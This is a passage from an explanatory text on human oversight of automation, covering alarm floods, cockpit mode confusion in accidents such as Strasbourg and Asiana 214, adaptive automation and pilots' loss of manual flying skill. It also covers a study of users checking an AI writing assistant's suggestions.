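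A trial could separate the two, but it would have to be enormous to measure deaths. Suppose missed alarms contribute to the death of one patient in 10,000, and a new alarm system halves that rate. A trial would need about 470,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that measured alarm counts and response times would need far fewer patients, but a fall in the number of alarms is weak evidence by itself, because switching off the monitors would also reduce it. A convincing trial would also check whether staff responded faster to the remaining alarms and whether they noticed emergencies that no longer triggered an alarm.

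### Alarm floods in industry

A refinery or power station can have too many alarms even if all of them are true. When one pump stops, the flow falls, a tank fills, a temperature rises, and each change may set off its own alarm. In July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and several hours later there was an explosion. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. They could not have read them all, let alone decided which ones mattered.

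Two widely used documents now set targets for the number of alarms per operator: EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both describe an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation. EEMUA 191 describes up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. ISA-18.2 defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood and recommends that floods occupy less than 1% of the time. The alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times the flood threshold.

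A plant needs both kinds of target. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, but a plant with 144 alarms in one hour and none in the other 23 would have the same daily average. Averages mostly reflect nuisance alarms in ordinary operation, but the operator most needs help during an upset.

To meet the targets, engineers can remove alarms that require no action, group those with a common cause and suppress those that an earlier alarm already explains. If a pump has stopped, for example, the operator may not need a separate warning about low flow. But if a leak is also reducing the flow, suppressing that warning would hide the only sign of it, so engineers have to anticipate such combinations.

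### Learning to filter alarms

Machine learning makes it possible to judge alarms without writing a rule for each combination. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, for instance, develops an algorithm that uses the circumstances of a clinical alarm to decide whether it is false. Such a filter can do better than raising the alarm threshold because it adds evidence. For example, if two independent sensors both show a normal pulse, an alarm from a third is more likely to be an error.

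Suppose a filter discards 90% of the false alarms in the earlier example and 2% of the real ones. In 100,000 checks, it would leave about 100 false alarms and 97 real ones. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real, as with the higher threshold, but the system would miss 3 events instead of 6. This advantage depends on how rarely the filter discards a real alarm, which staff on the ward can't observe because they never hear the alarms it removes.

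A hospital can measure this before it lets the filter silence anything. Staff continue to hear every alarm while the filter records which ones it would have discarded, and clinicians later classify the alarms, as Drew's nurse scientists did. To show that the filter loses fewer than 1% of real alarms, they would need it to keep about 300 real alarms in a row, the same run of successes as in the previous section. If only 9% of alarms are real, they would have to classify more than 3,300 alarms to find 300 real ones. The hospital would also have to repeat the test after changing its monitors or treating a different group of patients, since a filter trained on one ward's false alarms may not identify those on another.

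## Wrong mental models and mode confusion

An operator who responds to an alarm at once can still make things worse if they misunderstand what the automation is doing. Often the mistake concerns its *mode*, the operating state that determines how a machine treats its inputs. For example, Caps Lock makes a letter key type a capital instead of a small letter. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. Early research on mode errors mostly concerned simple devices such as word processors. Users of these devices tend to notice the mistake quickly, but in an aircraft the first sign of it may come much later.

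### The same digits on an A320

On early Airbus A320s, pilots used the same small window to set the autopilot's descent angle in degrees or its vertical speed in feet per minute, depending on the mode. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as −3.3, and one of 3,300 feet per minute as −33. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that pilots say these values differently ("two-point-five degrees", "two thousand five hundred feet") but see almost the same thing on the display. To know which one they have set, they must also check the mode.

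The difference is large. An aircraft's rate of descent is its speed over the ground multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. At 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet per minute, a 3.3-degree path gives

14,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet per minute

An aircraft in the wrong mode would descend about four times as fast.

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 began its descent towards Strasbourg from 5,000 feet. Two nautical miles later, it hit a mountain at 2,620 feet. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* says it should have been at 4,300 feet at that point. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* reports that the crew's conversation suggested they intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was set to descend at 3,300 feet per minute.

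Nobody has established how that happened. Adenot and Nehme suggest in *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis* that the captain may have forgotten to change the mode. He may instead have meant to use vertical speed but dialled the angle out of habit, because he had mentioned it in his briefing. The investigators, whose findings appear in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, did not rule out a fault in the control unit. The crew had prepared to land from the opposite direction, and the cockpit recording suggests they were paying more attention to their heading than to their height.

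The French Commission of Investigation (1993) recommended showing the two values in unambiguous units and repeating the chosen value on the main flight display. The Commission deliberately made recommendations that went beyond the causes it could demonstrate, so this one doesn't prove that a mode error caused the Strasbourg crash. The display was dangerous either way, because forgetting one step was enough to give a pilot the wrong descent.

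### What pilots misunderstood

Sarter and Woods studied how well pilots understood the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. Pilots can program this system to fly a whole route, or use simpler modes to hold a single heading, speed or altitude. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes and features they did not understand. These shares may be too high, because pilots who had been surprised had more reason to reply.

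The incidents they described are more informative than the percentages. One crew had programmed a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and the crew did not correct the entry. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the crew worked out why and started down, the aircraft was well above the programmed path, and the system made it descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back. Researchers call it an *automation surprise* when automation does something the operator did not expect.

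Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots on an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on airline routes, and six were finishing their training for it. Before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how he would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so he has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. Three of them realised their mistake when the experimenters asked about it directly. One of the four who included the step did not know why it was necessary.

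The pilots had trouble with other unusual situations too:

| Question or task | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 named both |
| Say at what altitude the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew |
| Cancel the automatic approach mode during the final descent | 7 knew no method, and 7 more mixed methods that work with methods that don't |

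On most routine tasks, by contrast, fewer than six pilots had any difficulty. The experimenters had designed the flight around known problems, so the 80% who forgot the autothrottle is not an estimate of how often pilots make mistakes in service. With a sample of 20, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is also wide, at roughly 56% to 94%. In a real takeoff, some pilots might have noticed the throttles moving and held them back. Still, the results are worrying, because a pilot who has to abandon a takeoff or avoid another aircraft has no time to experiment.

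Some of the pilots had not known about these gaps, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Routine flights seldom expose these gaps, because a pilot can rely on a few familiar modes for years. Questionnaires may not reveal all the problems either, since pilots can be unaware of what they don't know.

Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation before Bainbridge's paper, summed up the confusion in three questions he said pilots commonly asked: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods added a fourth, about how the aircraft had got into its current mode.

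### Mode changes without a command

Pilots ask that fourth question because the automation can change mode by itself. It may do so when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or to prevent a dangerous speed. If a 737-300 pilot selects too steep a climb, for instance, the autopilot may abandon the vertical speed he chose and switch to a mode that protects the airspeed. The survey produced 28 reports of surprise at changes like this. Word processor users have to do something before a mode error can cause harm, but pilots can get into trouble by doing nothing, because they don't know that they need to intervene.

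A command can also change the mode indirectly. Sarter and Woods discuss an A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. It was in a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot maintains speed by lowering the nose. Pilots could select this mode deliberately, but choosing a lower altitude also activated it if the aircraft was levelling off within 200 feet of its target altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise he was so close to the target and therefore had no reason to expect a new mode or check for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to restore engine power.

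### Comparing the pilot's model with the machine

In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a way to look for such traps before anyone flies the aircraft. An analyst lists the machine's states and the events that move it from one to another, then does the same for the simpler model the user is supposed to have. The analyst also specifies which states the user must tell apart to do the task. A computer can then run both models through every possible sequence of events and check for places where they diverge.

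A simplified version of the Bangalore trap has three machine states: normal descent, levelling off and open descent. Suppose the pilot's model contains only normal descent and open descent, and he believes that choosing a lower altitude never changes the mode. The two models then develop as follows:

| Event | Machine | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Normal descent | Normal descent |
| Aircraft comes within 200 feet of its target | Levelling off | Normal descent |
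| Pilot chooses a lower altitude | Open descent | Normal descent |

The last row is an error, because the pilot expects the automation to maintain the descent with suitable engine power when the engines are at idle. The cause is in the row above. A user can safely treat two machine states as one only if they require the same behaviour from him and every event takes both to states that he can also treat as one. If δ(*s*, *e*) is the state that follows state *s* after event *e*, then here

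δ(normal descent, choose lower altitude) = normal descent

δ(levelling off, choose lower altitude) = open descent

The altitude knob does different things during normal descent and levelling off, so the pilot must be able to tell the two states apart. A designer could add a clear indication of levelling off and teach pilots what the knob does in each state. Or the designer could make the knob do the same thing in both, so that a simpler mental model that doesn't distinguish them would be safe.

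The method also finds actions that exist only in the user's model. For example, six of the 20 pilots in the simulator thought they could cancel the approach mode by pressing its button again.

Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review this kind of analysis in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. It can prove mathematically whether a model has a given property, provided the model is small enough. Size matters because ten subsystems with five modes each have 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, possible combinations. A more basic limit is that the proof applies only to the user model the analyst wrote down. It can show that a properly trained pilot would have enough information, but not that real pilots remember the training or look at the right display.

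### A wrong model and a missing one

In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three people died. The aircraft had been too high, and the pilot selected a mode that he expected to bring it down. The altitude he had set was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the autothrottle in hold mode, where it stayed on but no longer adjusted engine power. The pilot believed it would add power if the aircraft became too slow, but it did not, and the speed fell to about 103 knots, when the target was 137.

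His mental model was wrong, but his ordinary experience had never contradicted it, because the autothrottle would have protected the speed in most other modes. Such a pilot needed practice with the exception rather than another lecture on what the autothrottle normally does.

The 737 MAX pilots, by contrast, had no model of MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in the two fatal accidents described earlier. Boeing had left it out of their manuals, so they had to interpret what was happening in terms of the faults they knew about. Boeing relied on the standard procedure for a runaway of the stabiliser trim, the tail adjustment that raises or lowers the nose. But a classic runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS moved the tail in bursts.

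Pilots could survive the fault without a correct model of the software, and could fail even when they had been told what to do. The day before the first accident, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely without knowing that MCAS existed. By the second accident, in March 2019, Boeing had told airlines how to respond. That crew also switched off the electric trim at first, but reported that they could not move the trim by hand. Pilots should still have been told about the software, because a crew that knows about it should recognise it sooner, and the crews in both accidents had little time.

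### The case against blaming the model

The pilots in all these cases had to work out what the automation was doing from scattered indications, and a designer could have made that easier. Mumaw's *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* lists what the interface should convey: the automation's state and targets, any limits on its ability to reach them, whether it is approaching an operational boundary, whether its data are valid, whether its actions are reasonable in the circumstances, and how the crew can intervene.

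Each accident fits at least one item on this list. At Strasbourg, the interface could have alerted the crew that 3,300 feet per minute might be too fast a descent so close to high ground. On the 737 MAX, it could have warned that the sensor data were invalid. The Asiana case is harder because the display did show that the autothrottle was on "hold", but that word is little help to a pilot who doesn't know what it implies. A message that nothing was controlling the aircraft's speed would have made the pilot's mistaken model much less dangerous.

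But better displays can't replace all of the pilot's knowledge. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* argues that pilots can do without the engineering details but must know where the system gets its information, what it controls and what its current targets are. Sarter and Woods also blame both poor feedback and gaps in pilots' mental models. They think each makes the other worse, since people can't correct a mistaken model if they never see the evidence against it. When the simulator cut off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, the main display showed this only by removing some symbols. A few pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display.

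Sarter and Woods would prefer fewer and simpler modes, but they recognise that customers want different functions. They also suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch, since pilots already have a lot to look at. They are more sceptical of software that blocks inappropriate actions. Such software would need information about the pilot's intentions, and without it might flag almost everything the pilot did.

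### Mental models of AI assistants

People have very different ideas of what AI assistants are. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Mehmood and others in which some people saw large language models as helpful tools and others saw them as suspicious actors. Rismani and colleagues wanted to know whether understanding a writing assistant better would make people check its work more carefully. There was some reason to expect this, because drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it than drivers who only know which buttons to press.

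The researchers recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use an assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced and filtered its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job application. On request, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue, and the researchers had put a spelling or grammatical mistake in two of every five.

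People who watched the longer video scored higher on questions about how the assistant worked, and later rated it as easier to use. But their finished letters contained more errors for their length, a moderate difference (*d* = 0.67), and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them, or how well their letters read apart from the errors.

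Knowing more about the assistant may have made people trust it too much, as Rismani and colleagues suggest, but the evidence is thin. In their pilot test with eight people, errors appeared in a smaller share of the suggestions accepted by people with the fuller explanation (11%) than of those accepted by the others (22%). In the main experiment, the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the share containing errors did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.084). The groups also differed in language, as 42% of those with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no significant effect of native language, but 48 people are too few to rule one out.

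The result is less surprising given what the longer video taught. A pilot who learns that the autothrottle stops protecting the speed in a certain mode can predict when he will have to intervene. Someone who learns that a language model generates several continuations and that a filter removes some of them still doesn't know which suggestion contains a mistake. The participants could see the mistakes without knowing how the system worked, and most of those interviewed said they had noticed some.

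The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that a general explanation of how an assistant works will make people better at checking its output. It did not test whether people check better after learning where the assistant tends to go wrong. It also used GPT-3.5, an older model, and planted mistakes that a careful reader could find on the page. To find an invented fact in a fluent letter, by contrast, a user has to know which claims to look up.

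## How automation shifts workload, and systems that adjust control

A pilot who understands every mode of the automation still has to choose one, enter the right values and check the result, sometimes with very little time. Earl Wiener used the term *clumsy automation* for automation that reduces workload when it is already low and adds to it when it is high. To fix this, researchers have proposed moving tasks between person and machine as conditions change, but they disagree about who should decide when to do so.

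### Workload in the cockpit

Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward report in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* that Wiener's pilots split almost evenly on a questionnaire statement that automation did not reduce total workload, because there was now more to monitor. About 55% also agreed that the automation still surprised them, so some of the extra work was probably finding out what it was doing.

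Wiener concluded in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the new cockpits required less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. Total workload could go up or down, and crews near airports had less time to look outside.

Automation's effect on workload depended on the phase of flight. A crew can program a route well in advance and let the flight management system follow it through the cruise. The system "makes life easy when there's nothing to do anyway", according to Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck*. During the approach, controllers may change the runway, altitude or speed at short notice, and the crew then has to reprogram the system, switch to a simpler mode or fly by hand. Reprogramming keeps one pilot looking down and typing while the aircraft is low and close to other traffic. A sudden change of runway can therefore create work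 that did not exist in simpler aircraft.

Sarter and Woods's survey of 737-300 pilots produced 54 reports of trouble entering data. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and the format for entering a new altitude restriction differed among them. A pilot who used the wrong format got the message "Invalid Entry", which did not help him find the right one. This often happened under time pressure, and it sometimes contributed to the aircraft violating its assigned altitude.

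A simple sum shows how the same system can save work in one phase and add it in another. If flying by hand takes *m* seconds of attention per minute, supervising the automation takes *s*, and setting it up takes *a* seconds in all, then over *T* minutes the automation saves attention when

*a* < (*m* − *s*) × *T*

Suppose a cockpit system saves the crew 10 seconds of work per minute and takes 120 seconds to program. Over a three-hour cruise, it saves 1,800 seconds, a net gain of 28 minutes after programming. If the runway changes five minutes before landing, the crew spends another 120 seconds reprogramming the system to save only 50, losing 70 seconds when it has the least time to spare. The automation still saves a lot of time over the whole flight, so a single NASA-TLX workload rating after landing could miss the problem. The same calculation applies to the time spent reviewing an AI assistant's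 output.

In 1998 Hutchins and colleagues asked 757 and 767 pilots at another airline to rate some of Wiener's statements, and got 562 usable replies from 2,909 questionnaires. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that automation did not reduce workload averaged 2.69, so on average the pilots leaned slightly towards thinking it did. But they also slightly agreed (3.17) that they sometimes spent more time setting up the automation than they would have spent flying by hand. Pilots with more total flying hours were less positive about workload, but those with more hours in automated aircraft were more positive, perhaps because practice makes the programming easier or because pilots who dislike it move to other aircraft.

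Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999) describes a later study of Continental Airlines pilots who were moving to the 757. They had high morale and generally liked the automation, but they still worried about having enough time to scan outside for other traffic.

Opinions can't establish whether the work itself increased. For *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication*, Wiener and his colleagues had volunteer crews fly a simulated mission in either a traditional DC-9 or the MD-88, an automated aircraft derived from it. The differences in performance were generally small, but all of them favoured the DC-9. The DC-9 crews also rated their workload lower. The study compared different pilots, so the aircraft may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that automation had made the job much easier.

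### A new monitor in the operating room

Clumsy automation can be hard for outsiders to notice because its users adapt to it. In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) observed anaesthetists during 22 heart and chest operations after their hospital introduced a new computerised patient monitor. The monitor combined functions in one system and automated some of them. Most of the operations involved a heart-lung machine, which takes over the patient's circulation while the surgeon works.

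The new monitor created physical and mental work, and tended to do so when the anaesthetists were already busy. When a patient comes off the heart-lung machine, for instance, the anaesthetist has to watch several pressures and adjust drugs at the same time, which makes it a bad time to search through menus for a display.

The anaesthetists made the monitor safe to use by giving up most of the flexibility its designers had built in. They changed the monitor, which Cook and Woods call *system tailoring*, for example by keeping the screen in one fixed arrangement. They also changed how they worked (*task tailoring*). They did as much of the set-up as they could in quiet periods and stuck to a few familiar routines so they wouldn't get lost in the menus.

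Cook and Woods did not measure patient outcomes, and they had no matching set of operations on the old equipment to show how much work the new monitor added overall. But their observations suggest that counting errors or complaints can be a misleading way to evaluate new equipment. A low count may only mean that skilled people are working around the equipment's problems, and their workarounds may fail when an operation takes an unusual course.

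### Moving tasks as conditions change

When automation helps at the wrong time, an obvious remedy is to vary the help. In *adaptive automation*, the system decides when to shift tasks between person and machine, while in *adaptable automation*, the person decides.

Some early experiments suggested that automation is best saved for busy periods. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do. The kind of work matters too. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. The pilots planned more when the emergency was in the aircraft, perhaps because the autopilot had freed them to think.

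An adaptive system works as a loop. It estimates the operator's workload from signs of how they are coping, and if the estimate is above a threshold, it moves a task to the automation. The move changes the operator's workload, which changes the next estimate. Designers have tried four main kinds of trigger.

With *critical events*, the system shifts tasks whenever a predefined event occurs, such as an engine fault or a descent below a certain altitude. Operators can learn these rules and know what to expect. But the rules don't depend on how the operator is doing, so an expert who is coping well gets the same help as a novice who isn't.

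*Measured performance* does take account of the person. If a pilot starts to miss readings, the system can take over some of the monitoring. But by then the pilot is already struggling, and the takeover may feel like a reprimand. Johnson (2025) reports in *Teaming With Technology* that, in experiments by Sauer and colleagues, this trigger sometimes increased people's workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with event triggers or letting them choose.

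*Physiological signs*, such as brain activity or heart rate, might reveal overload before performance suffers. Wilson and Russell tested this in 2007 with people controlling simulated drones. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, classified each person's workload as high or low in real time, and the system gave help when it was high. People performed better than they did with no help or with the same kind of help given at random, which suggests that the timing mattered as well as the help itself. The benefit was larger when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered help for each person individually instead of using a group average, so an employer would probably have to calibrate such a system for every operator.

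Even a good classifier can raise frequent false alarms. One that assesses the operator's state every 10 seconds makes 360 assessments an hour. If it wrongly detects overload in 5% of normal cases, it will raise up to 18 false alarms in an hour of ordinary work, and each one could take a task away from an operator who was managing well.

The last kind of trigger is a *model of the operator*, which predicts workload from the tasks at hand. It requires no sensors on the body, but its predictions don't account for whether a particular pilot slept badly.

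### A rule based on waiting tasks

In 1979 Chu and Rouse studied a model-based rule simple enough to follow by hand. As Bainbridge describes it, the computer took over decision making when the pilot had one other task waiting while flying manually, or three while the autopilot was flying.

The two thresholds make sense because a pilot who is flying by hand gets through other tasks more slowly. If, for example, each decision takes 30 seconds by hand and 10 seconds on autopilot, then one task waiting during manual flight and three waiting on autopilot are both a 30-second backlog.

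Suppose the computer returns the decisions as soon as the queue falls below the threshold. The same sequence of waiting tasks would then produce these results:

| Minute | Tasks waiting | Who decides if the pilot is steering | Who decides if the autopilot is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pilot | Pilot |
| 2 | 1 | Computer | Pilot |
| 3 | 0 | Pilot | Pilot |
| 4 | 1 | Computer | Pilot |
| 5 | 3 | Computer | Computer |
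| 6 | 2 | Computer | Pilot |
| 7 | 0 | Pilot | Pilot |

The pilot who is steering goes through four changes of responsibility in seven minutes. This can happen because the help works. Once the computer has shortened the queue, it hands the decisions back, and the queue grows again. Thermostats that switch a boiler on and off too often have the same problem. One solution is to set a minimum period of help. If the computer had to keep the decisions for at least three minutes, there would be two changes instead of four, but in minute 3 the computer would still be making decisions that the pilot had time to make.

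Each change of control creates problems. Ephrath and Young noted that people need time to shift from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. An operator who doesn't notice a change may also leave a task undone because he thinks the computer is doing it.

### Giving tasks back

Adaptive systems can also return work to people to keep them from losing track of what the automation is doing. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engine readings. The participants were supposed to notice when the automation failed, and they did this poorly for the first 40 minutes.

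Some of them then did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes. In one group, everybody did this on a fixed schedule, which the researchers called model-based. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did it. A comparison group monitored the automation throughout. After the automation resumed, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures than they had before.

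This result supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take hands-on control for part of every shift. But the experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it can't show how often operators would need another. The automation also failed repeatedly, unlike most equipment in service. The two uses of adaptive automation can also conflict. A system that returns a task to refresh the operator's attention must do so when the operator has time to spare, or it becomes clumsy automation itself.

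### The 2025 meta-analysis

Johnson combined 35 experiments published since 2000 that compared adaptive automation with manual control or with automation that did not change. She measured the difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Positive values mean adaptive automation gave the better result.

| Outcome | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
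|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than for the others |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

If scores follow a normal curve, a *g* of 0.50 means that the average person with adaptive automation reported a lower workload than about 69% of the people without it. For performance, the figure is about 64%. These gains would be useful if they held up at work.

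There are several reasons not to rely on them. Johnson gives rounded values and doesn't list the 35 studies, so nobody can redo the calculation. She says in her methods section that she will report standard statistics on how much the studies disagreed, but the results don't include them. The three intervals she gives figures for are all 0.50 wide, which would be an odd coincidence if different studies measured different outcomes. Two papers she cites for the workload result are missing from the reference list, and two links in that list carry a tag from ChatGPT. The tag doesn't mean the references are wrong, but it is another reason to want the underlying data.

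The comparison with manual control is also too broad, because an adaptive system may do better only because automation helps. To show that *adapting* helps, the system has to outperform one that gives the same amount of help at fixed or random times, as Wilson and Russell's did. The meta-analysis also included systems in which the user did the switching, so its averages can't show whether the person or the machine should control the switching.

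Johnson reports that triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest gains, followed by event triggers and then performance triggers, but she gives no figures for this ranking. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two had participants do the task by hand afterwards; one found no difference between adaptive and unchanging support, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

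### Who should decide?

The main objection to adaptive automation is that it adds one more thing for the operator to track. A pilot who already wonders what the automation will do next must also wonder when it will take over a task or give one back. Adaptable automation avoids this because the operator orders each change and so is seldom surprised by it. But ordering a change takes attention, which is scarcest when the operator most needs help.

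People may also choose badly. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it more often when loads were heavy. This is the wrong way round for managing workload. But it may have been sensible if the operators had good reason to distrust the computer with difficult cases, and a system that forced its help on them would then have done harm.

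The experiments by Sauer and colleagues slightly favor letting people choose. Under high stress, people with adaptable automation worked more actively and felt more confident than people with adaptive automation. In a low-stress setting, neither had a clear advantage in performance on the main task. Gloria Calhoun, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, argued for leaving the choice to the operator in a 2022 review, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*.

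As a compromise, the system can propose a change for the operator to approve. Johnson favours a version of this in which the system can act by itself, but explains why and lets the operator overrule it quickly. If a busy operator doesn't answer a proposal, the system has to either wait (level 5 of the ten-level scale) or go ahead (level 6). If it goes ahead, the operator may not know it has helped.

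In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a playbook, like a sports team's, to reduce the effort of delegating to machines. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know what to do because they have practised it. Similarly, someone in charge of several drones might call a play for watching a building, and the software would choose the aircraft, plan the routes and divide up the work.

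For this to work, the person and the software need a shared description of the task, broken down into smaller and smaller parts. The operator can then give instructions at any level of detail. She can name the building and leave the rest to the software if she has only ten seconds, or rule out one route, insist on a particular aircraft or plan a whole leg herself if she has ten minutes. Because she chooses how much to automate each time, she knows what she has handed over.

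Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning drone missions. Their approach seems to handle the problem of clumsy automation better than a fixed menu of modes does, because the operator can give a short command when there is little time. This works only if someone has written the right play in advance. In a situation that nobody foresaw, the operator has to assemble a plan from smaller parts or take over by hand, possibly in a hurry.

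## Loss of skill and aviation's response

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose the skills that automation left them little chance to practise, but she had no measurements. Researchers have since tested airline pilots in simulators with the automation switched off. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what had failed.

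*Hand-flying* means moving the controls to hold the aircraft's path and speed. *Instrument scanning* means looking from one instrument to the next in a practised order to see what the aircraft is doing. Pilots also need cognitive skills, such as working out their position, remembering what comes next and recognising a faulty instrument.

Different devices take over different skills. The autopilot moves the controls. The flight director calculates where the pilot should steer and shows it on the main display, which removes much of the need to scan the instruments. The flight management computer navigates. A pilot who switches off only the autopilot therefore practises little besides hand-flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots about their habits. To stay in practice, eleven at least sometimes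 flew with only the autopilot off, and two switched off the flight director as well. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer.

### Hand-flying and recent practice

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline. Each pilot flew a simulated instrument approach in a crosswind with one working engine and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They could not see the runway through the cloud and had to climb away. An examiner rated the handling as good for 78% of the pilots and tolerable but weak for the other 22%. All 66 had just passed their regular licence check.

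Performance was significantly related to recent practice but not to total flying hours. Among the 46 pilots in this analysis, those who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed (*r* = −0.44 with the variation in speed), which accounts for about 19% of the differences between pilots. Airspeed matters because an aircraft that gets too slow can stall.

Ebbatson and his colleagues published the work as a journal article in 2010. It is better evidence about recent practice than about career experience. Ebbatson had 74 measures of each pilot's flying, so about four should correlate with any given factor at the 5% level by chance. Twelve correlated with recent practice, though most of these described how pilots moved the controls rather than how well the aircraft kept to its path. Only six correlated with hours in older, less automated airliners, and none of those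 measured path or speed.

Even the link with recent practice may partly run the other way, since pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. Long-haul pilots have less choice, because they make only a few landings a month. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, used this difference to compare 126 randomly selected pilots at a European airline:

| Group | Mean age | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
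|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

The pilots approached Munich in a simulator, in gusty wind and with cloud down to 270 feet. Eight minutes before touchdown, the autopilot and flight director failed. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, and whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted accuracy better than any other factor. Age and time since training are unlikely to be the main explanation, because the long-haul first officers were younger than the short-haul captains and had left flight school six years more recently.

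*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared the two extreme groups, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers, in a similar test. Seven of the 27 captains went outside the limits for a licence test, compared with 2 of the 30 first officers. With counts this small, the gap could be chance (an exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.07). But the captains' typical error was more than twice as large, both sideways and vertically, and that difference is hard to attribute to chance.

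The short-haul pilots also all flew the Airbus A320, while the long-haul pilots all flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but comparing the fleets still can't fully separate the effect of lack of practice from that of aircraft type. Some of what looks like lost skill could also be a different style of flying. In *Stirring the Pot*, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) studied the same 126 pilots again and found that long-haul pilots more often left a small, steady error uncorrected instead of trying to follow the exact path. This saves effort and might be sensible in a heavy aircraft.

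These researchers also did not test the same pilots before and after a period with little practice. In Ebbatson's research, 77% of the pilots believed that automation had made their own flying worse, but pilots are not very good judges of this. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation and found their performance below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck and Kirchner's paper, Gillen's pilots had rated their own flying as better than it was.

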